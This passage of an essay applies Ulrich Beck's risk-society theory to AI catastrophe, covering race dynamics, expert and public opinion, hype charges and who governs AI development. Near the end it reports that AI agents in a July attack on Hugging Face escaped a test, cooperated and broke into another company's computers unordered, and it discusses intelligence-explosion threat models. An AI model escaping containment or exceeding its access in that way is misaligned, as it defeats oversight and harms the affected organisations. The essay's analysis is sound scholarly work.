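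The prospect of sharing in a disaster doesn't always persuade people to leave the industry that might cause it. MyJoyOnline's *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Given that work, he may reasonably believe that leaving would increase the risk.

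### Why a race makes it worse

A firm may also think the disaster will happen whether or not it takes part. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team at Anthropic, says developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals, according to Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă să construiască sisteme*. If a rival would build the same system anyway, a firm that stops gives up its gain and remains just as exposed to the risk.

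Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster.

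A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the one that caused it, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0 and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.3. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is worthwhile when e × s is greater than 0.3, so the leader can't raise s above 0.3/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

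| Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race to build AI, both teams would lose everything in a disaster, yet they run a 70% risk of one when their rivalry is bitter enough. Adding more teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a follower that knows it is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

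The result depends on assuming that safety always slows a team down and that the first team wins everything. The model also leaves out smaller harms before a catastrophe. If a careless company suffered a costly failure early, it would have a selfish reason to slow down before it built anything capable of killing everyone. The lawsuits against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack are a cost of this kind. Beck's boomerang is therefore most useful for preventing extinction when the company responsible is harmed by an early accident that people survive.

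### Catastrophes that money can soften

Most catastrophes would leave survivors, and some survivors would have bought better protection than others. In a long power cut, an executive with a generator and a well would suffer less than a tenant on the twentieth floor. A shelter like Henry's might protect people from an engineered disease, but it would be useless against an AI system that had the goal of killing everyone and could find them. Even in a smaller disaster, a shelter depends on outsiders such as guards, pilots and doctors, who may prefer to look after their own families.

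Protection of this kind can lead the firm to accept more risk. If a refuge reduces the owner's loss from 1,000 to 500, the highest risk he will accept for a gain of 100 rises from about 9% to about 17%, while the tenant's loss stays the same. Curran is therefore most likely to be right about catastrophes that are terrible for most people and survivable for a few. In those cases, wealth would both reduce the producers' losses and make them more willing to risk a catastrophe.

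Researchers could test this after a serious but limited AI disaster, such as an attack that shut down hospitals and banks. They would compare how much money, health and time different groups lost with how much each had earned from the technology. Beck would be right if the executives and early investors lost heavily and their companies became more careful as a result. If those people had already sold their shares before the disaster and recovered from it within weeks, while hospital patients did not, the evidence would support Curran.

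Nobody could run that test after an extinction, so any evidence has to come from decisions people make beforehand. Researchers could ask developers in confidence how likely they think a catastrophe is, and see whether those with the highest estimates approve fewer dangerous projects. They could also compare executives whose fortunes are tied up in company shares with executives who have sold their shares and bought land in New Zealand. If both groups take the same risks, having more to lose is not making the first group more careful.

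## Do experts and publics divide as predicted?

Fear of an AI disaster can restrain a company only if somebody recognizes the danger in time. Beck thought people in a risk society come to recognize dangers through public quarrels between experts. He described these quarrels in chapters 1 and 7 of *Risk Society*, in enough detail to check his account against what researchers and the public think about AI.

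### How science turned on itself

Beck distinguishes two stages in the relationship between science and the public. In **primary scientization**, scientists study things that science did not make, such as wild nature and old customs. They argue freely among themselves but present their results to everyone else as settled knowledge, partly because customers do not pay for admitted doubts. When a treatment or a machine fails, the profession handles the failure internally and uses it to justify more research.

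In **reflexive scientization**, scientists increasingly have to study problems that earlier science helped to cause. A biologist who finds pesticide in birds' eggs is criticizing the work of chemists with methods the chemists accept, so the chemists can no longer settle the matter privately. Beck says that even a few scientists will hold many conflicting opinions. He thinks science lost authority because it succeeded in teaching so many people to demand evidence that they began to demand it from scientists.

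His main example is the environmental movement. Early conservationists wanted to save a particular wood or species, and opponents could dismiss them as enemies of progress. Then biologists in the United States published research, in language the public could understand, on what industry was doing to living systems. Protesters used this research and began to criticize industrialization in general. Because few of them could make the measurements they now relied on, they came to depend on **counter-experts**, people with scientific standing who dispute an official or industrial assessment.

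Companies and governments can exploit the same disagreements. Beck compares the sciences to self-service shops for wealthy customers who need arguments. A minister can sometimes decide a policy in advance by choosing which experts sit on the advisory panel.

Beck's account implies four predictions about a new and dangerous technology:

- Experts contradict one another in public.
- Critics attack the technology with scientific arguments.
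- Experts and the public talk past each other, because the experts calculate the odds of an accident while the public asks whether the technology is worth having.
- The industry's own technicians reassure people, and outsiders give the warnings.

The third and fourth predictions come from Beck's claim that technicians treat the public like first-semester engineering students, who mean well but know nothing and would calm down if given the facts. He replies that any statement about acceptable risk includes a view of how people want to live, on which engineers have no special authority. One of his examples of official reassurance is a West German instruction sheet from 1959, which advised people caught in a nuclear attack to shelter behind a heavy table or desk and added that not every cellar has to cave in.

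### What the sheep farmers knew

Brian Wynne, who co-wrote the introduction to *Risk Society*, thinks Beck gives too much credit to experts, including the dissenting ones. His evidence comes from interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl there in May 1986. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely, and 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote.

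The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. Officials had advised farmers to keep their lambs until the levels fell. Farmers who did so had problems with grazing, and some lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

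Researchers also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when they can't roam. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

Many farmers suspected that much of the caesium came from Sellafield, a large nuclear complex close to the contaminated hills. Almost all official scientists said it did not. They pointed to the ratio of two forms of caesium, which was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. So the farmers had hardly any counter-experts to follow. When Wynne asked why they disbelieved the scientists, many talked about a 1957 fire at the site and the secrecy around it. The scientists had also been wrong about the three weeks and had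 not admitted it. One farmer said that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed a radiation test, but only about three failed when the inspector repeated it.

Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right that some of the contamination was older, though this doesn't prove that Sellafield was the main source.

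Wynne (2004), in an essay that appeared in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, turns this into an objection to both Beck and Giddens. He says they mistake the absence of protest for trust, when people may feel that they depend on an institution and can't change it. He also suspects that public distrust often comes before open disagreement between experts and helps to sustain it. In the 1970s, for example, people near Sellafield said unusually many local children had leukaemia. The plant's operators and the health authorities rejected the claim, and a researcher working for environmental groups couldn't get the data to check it. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess but couldn't identify its cause. People then routinely credited the inquiry with discovering the excess.

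Wynne (1996), in *Patronising Joe Public*, similarly argues from the BSE case that people judge how far they can rely on the institutions in charge, as well as the physical danger. A scientific committee had not called for a ban on cattle offal in human food, and its chairman, Richard Southwood, later explained that "we felt it was a no-goer" with the agriculture ministry. Ministers could then say they were following scientific advice. A shopper had good reason to distrust them, even if she knew nothing about brain diseases.

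In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans re-examine the Cumbrian case. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from the expertise needed to talk with its specialists. They argue that the farmers were experts on hill sheep who had no certificates, so their success doesn't show that the general public should help decide technical questions. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) replied to this line of criticism that he had been asking who gets to define what a dispute is about.

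A translator who uses AI every day may know more about its mistakes in her language than its engineers do. But almost nobody has experience of an AI system that could escape human control, so on that risk most people can judge only the institutions involved.

### What Pew found

The best comparison of expert and public views comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts, conducted from 14 August to 31 October 2024.

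| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
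| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Pew selected the adults to represent the country but drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, so the second column describes only the experts who replied. Most of them were probably men. AI was expected to have a positive effect on the country by 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts, and the overall figure of 56% would fit a group that was about three-quarters men. An equal split would have given about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

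Pew found an even wider gap over genetically modified food, at 51 percentage points against 39 for AI's effect on the country. Its *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) reported that 88% of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought such food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of 2,002 US adults. The questions differ, since one was about the safety of food already on sale and the other called for a forecast. But the food survey is awkward for Beck, because the scientists largely agreed and most of the public still didn't believe them. People in Cumbria also distrusted experts who weren't divided.

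### Do experts contradict one another?

AI researchers are certainly divided over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16%.

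Debating doesn't necessarily bring such estimates closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) debate threats to humanity for several months. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

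The field's founders disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Beck's first prediction is therefore correct for AI, but it was an easy one to make, because nobody can test claims about systems that don't exist yet.

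### Do critics use science?

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of AI research and help build better systems, which then do the research faster. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a developer can run many copies of a system at once. Years of progress might then take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion.

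Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. Five generations would take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, or just under two years. If research gets harder fast enough to cancel the gain, each generation still takes 12 months and five take five years. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors call the evidence preliminary, and according to the Greek site InfoCom, they accept that limited computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion.

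This is scientific criticism of science, as Beck predicted. Beck's biologists could sample a river without the factory owner's permission, but much of the evidence here comes from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Outsiders can't easily check that figure. The paper therefore proposes placing auditors inside the companies, which would also have to report how much of their research they have automated.

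The public relies less on scientific arguments. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of 5,023 US adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. People can reach that view by watching their children do homework. Pew's earlier surveys found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT and the best-known expert warnings of 2023. This supports Wynne's view that public unease can come before expert warnings. The share had risen to 52% by August 2023, but ChatGPT and the warnings arrived within months of each other, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

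### Facts and acceptable risks

Two people can disagree about whether a risk from AI is acceptable or about how large it is. An engineer and a teacher might both put the chance of a disaster at 5%, but only the engineer thinks possible cures for disease justify the risk. Better evidence about the probability would not settle their disagreement. It could if they agreed that any chance above 1% is too high but disagreed about whether the true figure is 0.1% or 10%.

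The differing estimates of extinction risk reflect a disagreement about facts. They don't show what chance of extinction a superforecaster or an AI expert would accept. Pew's question about truck drivers is also factual. The experts were more pessimistic on that question, with 62% expecting AI to reduce the number of such jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

Job loss in general involves both kinds of disagreement. In the public survey, seven people were highly concerned about it for every eight who expected fewer jobs. If the same ratio had held among the experts, about 34% of them would have been highly concerned, but only 25% were. This suggests that different forecasts explain about 22 of the 31 points between the groups, though the estimate is rough because some people worry about losses they don't expect. The other 9 points may reflect how much people mind the loss, or who they think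 will suffer it. Most of the experts expected to benefit from AI themselves, which could make other people's losses easier to accept.

Beck's prediction that experts and the public talk past each other holds up less well on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups also lacked confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. The two groups want similar things from the government even though they differ sharply over whether AI will be good for them. However, a survey can miss some of their differences because the pollster chooses the questions. Wynne's farmers had wanted to discuss the 1957 fire, but nobody studying caesium had thought to ask about it.

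### Who reassures and who warns?

Beck's prediction that technicians would offer reassurance fails most clearly among the leading figures in AI. The September paper has 22 authors, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. InfoCom reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

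In Beck's terms, Hinton is a counter-expert who helped invent the technology he criticizes, and Pachocki is an industry scientist who shares much of the criticism. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs set a precedent when they later campaigned for international control. Beck wrote a great deal about nuclear danger but paid little attention to such scientists.

Insiders may warn more about AI because they see new systems first, and because some joined the industry out of concern about AI's dangers. Others suspect them of using the warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. A scientist can also be alarmed about future systems while defending the one her company sells today, in which case part of Beck's prediction would still hold.

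The prediction holds better for less famous experts. As a group, Pew's experts were much more positive about AI than the public. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Newspaper readers who hear mainly from Hinton and Clark could easily misjudge what the average AI researcher thinks.

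If Wynne is right, warnings from inside the industry may not persuade the public either. The Cumbrian farmers disbelieved reassurance from institutions that had misled them, and people who distrust an AI company have the same reason to doubt its scientists when they warn of danger. Many will look at whether the company changes what it does.

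## Are warnings of AI catastrophe foresight or hype?

A scientist at an AI company who warns of catastrophe is also telling people how powerful the company's products may become. Some listeners take the warning as honest foresight and others as advertising. Beck heard similar doubts about environmental dangers. In his 2006 lecture, he recalled a distinguished colleague at a British conference who asked whether the idea of a risk society had a "German taste" of security and wealth, adding that Britain could not afford to be one. By his account, the BSE crisis broke out in Britain a couple of months later.

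### How people present a danger that has not happened

Beck distinguishes risk from catastrophe. A risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, so nobody can photograph it or count its victims. It gains political force only when people present it through graphs, images, slogans and news reports. Beck calls this **staging**, though he does not mean that the danger is fake.

*Scoping endangered futures* (Blok, 2017) shows how this works for climate change. Nobody can see or smell carbon dioxide, so people depend on images such as the United Nations climate panel's graphs of warming up to 2100, which are now familiar from the news. These graphs stage the risk using climate models. The disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* stages it without them, alerting audiences to sudden climate change but sometimes making it harder for them to tell science from drama.

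Anticipating a catastrophe can change people's behaviour even if it never comes. In August 2006 British police arrested men they suspected of planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. No bomb went off, but by November passengers across the European Union could no longer carry large bottles of liquid through airport security.

Beck concludes that it is "irrelevant" whether our world is objectively safer than others, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. That may be true of politics, but it doesn't help anyone decide which warnings to believe. Two examples from Beck's lecture show the difficulty. In 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFC refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, and later measurements confirmed this. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists,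 and inspectors found no stockpiles. Campaigners and governments staged both dangers, so nobody could have told from the staging alone which was real.

People also stage safety. Beck mentions ministers who jumped into rivers or had their children eat hamburgers to prove that everything was under control. An AI company that publicizes reassuring test results before a launch is staging safety too, even if the results are correct.

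### Scaremongering or a cover-up

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The statement is almost pure staging, since it gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen and relies on readers' existing ideas of plague and nuclear war. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about the details could sign it, but outsiders had little they could test. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject soon reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments might have taken an interest without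 the statement, because ChatGPT had been popular for months.

Giddens describes a dilemma for people who think they have found a danger. They have to make a fuss, or nobody will believe the risk is real. If the danger then turns out to be small, others will accuse them of scaremongering. If they decide the risk is slight and keep quiet, and disaster follows, others will accuse them of a cover-up. A disaster may also fail to happen because the warning worked. Giddens's example is a government that frightens people into safer sex. If AIDS then spreads less than predicted, people will ask why the government scared everyone.

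Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, which precautions would reduce to 5%. If ten years pass without precautions or a disaster, people should lower their estimate that the danger was real to about 33%. If they took precautions and no disaster occurred, they should lower it only to about 49%. In that case they have learned almost nothing about whether the warning was right, though many will feel that it was proven wrong.

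BSE provided evidence both for people who say risks are played down and for people who say they are exaggerated. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain, which discredited the ministers who called beef safe, but the death toll was far below the worst forecasts.

A politician who thinks only about blame has more reason to neglect the risk of human extinction than the risk of a smaller disaster. Beck thought politicians would tend to overreact to risks because they are blamed more for doing too little than for doing too much. This is plausible for terrorism, since voters survive an attack and can punish the government that failed to prevent it. After extinction, nobody would be left to complain of a cover-up, while people who warned of it could still be ridiculed if it didn't happen.

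By late 2026, some critics accused OpenAI and the rest of the AI industry of exaggerating the danger of future systems, while California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about safety. Both accusations could be true, because a company can exaggerate the danger of its next system while playing down harm from its current one.

The paper on an intelligence explosion that Hinton, Bengio and others published in September 2026 is easier to assess than the 2023 sentence because it describes a mechanism. If AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress did not speed up, the central fear would seem much less plausible.

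The attack on Hugging Face that July had also given people a real event to point to. Beck says that a risk turns into a catastrophe when it becomes real, and then moves on to whatever people fear next. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but people can now use it to stage much larger dangers.

### The hype charge

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word **criti-hype** in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. For example, a company boasts that its software can control what people buy, and a critic calls this terrifying, though neither has checked whether the software works.

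Warnings about AI can help sell it in the same way, because a system that could end civilization could presumably also handle a company's accounts. An investor might doubt that AI could end civilization but still invest because they believe it could do the accounts.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an earlier charge by one of its authors that wealthy groups in the global North attract more capital to the digital economy by presenting AI as an existential risk, while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Misinformation campaigns in Kenya, for example, were doing harm before large language models existed. The article doesn't dismiss existential risk altogether, but it objects to ranking it above every other danger.

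Warnings can also bring regulation that suits the largest companies. Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the most powerful AI systems should require a licence, two weeks before he signed the 2023 statement. If a licence cost $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a small competitor might have to close. The large company would then have a reason to support licences even if its leaders thought the danger was small, although that would not make licences a bad idea.

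The most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. In a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. A House of Lords committee found fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, however, and noted that nobody had reliable early-warning signs.

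The worry that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from other risks is older than ChatGPT. One humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that vivid thought experiments make an AI catastrophe very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean it is the greatest risk.

Warnings can also hide who is responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when organizations describe AI systems as more independent than they are, they obscure the human decisions behind them. If a scientist says that AI might decide to kill us, listeners may forget to ask who chose to build it. This would be a source of organized irresponsibility beyond those Beck described.

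This can happen without anyone lying. A researcher may be sincerely afraid, a journalist may report the fear accurately, and an investor may reasonably draw conclusions about the company's prospects. If the result is a faster AI race, it is a side effect in Beck's sense, and an accusation of bad faith would not explain it.

### What defenders can answer

People warned about intelligent machines long before anyone could profit from doing so. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion and added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. OpenAI did not exist until 2015, so AI companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful later.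 OpenAI's founders cited the danger as a reason to start the company, which suggests that old and disinterested warnings can also help launch a business.

Some people have also left jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them.

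*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats such agreements as evidence against the idea that OpenAI uses existential risk as a distraction, because they restricted discussion of all harms. Pressuring departing employees into silence would be odd if warnings were good advertising. The agreements don't settle the matter, though, because the company might welcome warnings about AI in general and still fear one about its own carelessness.

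*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also breaks the distraction charge into steps. A critic has to show that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise drew attention away from present harms. The second step is weak for the 2023 boom, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the extinction statement. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush alarmed people. Warnings may still have helped companies raise money later.

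*Big bang, low bar* argues instead that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Calling extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk", as an article in the *Washington Post* did, is therefore not a reason to dismiss it. In Beck's terms, every risk is hypothetical until it happens. But anyone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any action, so a warning needs at least a plausible mechanism and some evidence for its steps before the principle applies. Beck quotes Ewald's view that precaution requires us to imagine what a malicious demon might have hidden in an innocent project, and warns that this blurs the line between rationality and hysteria.

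### Do the warnings distract people?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

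In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

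The table compares the existential-risk group with the control group. A positive number means the frightening headlines raised the rating, and "clear" means statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.25 | Yes |
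| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.12 | No |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| The same | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In February they also slightly raised concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

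The drop of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence for distraction. It looked highly significant before the correction for multiple tests, but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance afterward. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of them were true, a 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average. The larger experiment in June also found a small change in the opposite direction. Chance is a likely explanation, though the May result is a reason to repeat the test.

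The experiments have clear limits. Participants were volunteers on a survey website who read a few headlines once. Most, including those in the control group, had probably already heard of AI doom. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and time spent on extinction can't be spent on biased hiring software.

More than a year later, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It contrasted the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Their claim is about institutions, so it could be right even if the experimental findings are too.

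Researchers could examine budgets and hearings to find out whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out work on present harms. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on present harms from AI. After a wave of warnings, it adds $50 million for research on catastrophe. The share for present harms drops from 100% to 67%, but the amount spent on them stays the same. If the government instead takes the $50 million from the existing budget, the warnings have crowded out other work. The share falls in both cases, so a critic who reports only the share can't tell them apart.

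### Motive, effect and truth

People arguing about hype ask why someone gave a warning, what effect it had and whether it was true, and they often treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. The table separates the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and Good warned before AI companies existed | Whether the idea began as marketing | Why executives repeat it now |
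| Employees risked their money, companies paused training, executives built refuges | Whether the speakers are sincere | Whether they are right |
| Investment surged before the 2023 statement | Whether warnings started the boom | Whether they later added to it |
| Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Whether headlines distract individuals | Whether warnings distract governments |
| Expert surveys | How many researchers share the worry | Whether the majority is right |
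| Tests of AI systems and incidents such as the July attack | Whether some steps towards a catastrophe are possible | Whether the remaining steps would follow |

People can easily overrate sacrifice as evidence that a warning is true. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave up their property because they expected Christ to return that October. They were sincere but wrong. The *Washington Post* article quoted critics who thought claims of an AI apocalypse sounded "closer to a religion than research", and sacrifice alone isn't enough to prove those critics wrong.

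A speaker's motive matters when listeners have no other evidence. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A warning from someone who loses by giving it deserves more weight. But once outsiders can examine the system, their results count for more than anyone's reasons for speaking. A shopkeeper who sells smoke alarms has a motive to tell a customer that her wiring is dangerous, but an electrician can check whether it is.

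A warning can have good effects without being true. In his 2006 lecture, Beck argued that public debate about feared side effects gives people a say in decisions that companies would otherwise make without them. Warnings about AI might similarly lead to better security and more honest companies, even if no system could ever have caused extinction. Correct warnings might also make the danger worse by persuading governments to race for a technology that sounded so powerful.

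On present evidence, the charge of hype is stronger when it concerns the warnings' effects on companies and regulation than when it concerns their effect on public attention. It is weakest as an argument that the danger is unreal. The July attack showed that AI agents can escape a test, cooperate and break into another company's computers without anyone ordering them to, which supports one part of the warnings. It does not show that they could keep control of those computers against determined people, or that they would aim to harm anyone. Independent researchers could test some of these possibilities on isolated systems if the companies gave them access.

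## Who decides the course of AI development?

The developer of a new AI model decides what to train, what to test, when to release it and whether outside researchers can examine it. Beck would have called these decisions **subpolitics**, since people make them outside parliament and government. On his account, somebody decides where a technology is going, but without a mandate from the people who will live with it. Giddens's image of the juggernaut suggests instead that competition pushes every company and country forward and that nobody fully controls the direction.

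If a handful of executives decide the course of AI development, a parliament or a court can try to change their decisions, but restraining one company may do little except let another take its place if competition drives them all. Some evidence comes from 2026, when AI companies rewrote promises, paused training, asked for help in slowing down and signed an accord with the American president.

### Parliament finds out later

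In the last chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck describes industrial society as only half democratic. People vote for the politicians who set taxes and run schools, but decisions about research and investment count as private business, even when they change daily life more than a new law would. Most people accepted this while they believed that technical progress was bound to improve society. "Progress replaces voting," Beck writes. In his view, people who believe in progress agree in advance to consequences that nobody has described to them.

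Companies also keep their plans secret for competitive reasons, so politicians hear about a technology only after somebody has committed money to it. By then, anyone who objects is threatening an investment and the jobs that depend on it. Beck points out that parliaments vote at most on whether to subsidize microelectronics or genetic technology, not on whether to develop them. A government then has to defend decisions that companies made and deal with the side effects.

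Medicine is Beck's extreme case. In vitro fertilization (IVF) allowed doctors to create human embryos in a laboratory, which raised questions about who a child's parents are and what anyone may do with spare embryos. Germany recorded more than 70 births from IVF between 1978 and 1982, and the total had passed 600 by early 1984. Expert commissions around the world were still drafting their reports on the consequences, and any parliament that took up the subject was debating a practice already in use.

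Doctors could do this because their profession carries out its own research, trains its own successors and applies the results in its own clinics. Beck calls the profession "its own parliament and its own government" in matters of medical progress. Even a judge in a malpractice case has to rely on standards that doctors wrote. Many doctors are employees with ordinary careers who can help to transform family life but have little power themselves, and Beck doesn't accuse individual doctors of seizing power.

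A frontier developer resembles the clinic in some respects. It does the research, uses new models in its own offices before anyone else and writes many of the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. But it faces more competition than a hospital, since investors and customers can go elsewhere. Beck thought engineers had less freedom than doctors because engineers have to apply their findings under industry's standards.

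The IVF example also turned out less bleak than Beck feared. In 1990 the German parliament passed the Embryo Protection Act, which left IVF legal but banned egg donation and the creation of embryos for research. Parliament acted years after the first IVF births, yet it stopped practices that some other countries allow. Acting late matters most when the harm can't be undone, and many researchers fear that the most capable AI could cause such harm.

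Besides companies and laboratories, Beck finds subpolitics in citizens' groups, the courts, the press and professionals who criticize their own field, and he wanted the law to protect them. He argued that employees should have a right to criticize their own organization, comparable to the right to strike, because often only people with technical knowledge can recognize a danger or see how to avoid it.

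### Full speed by default

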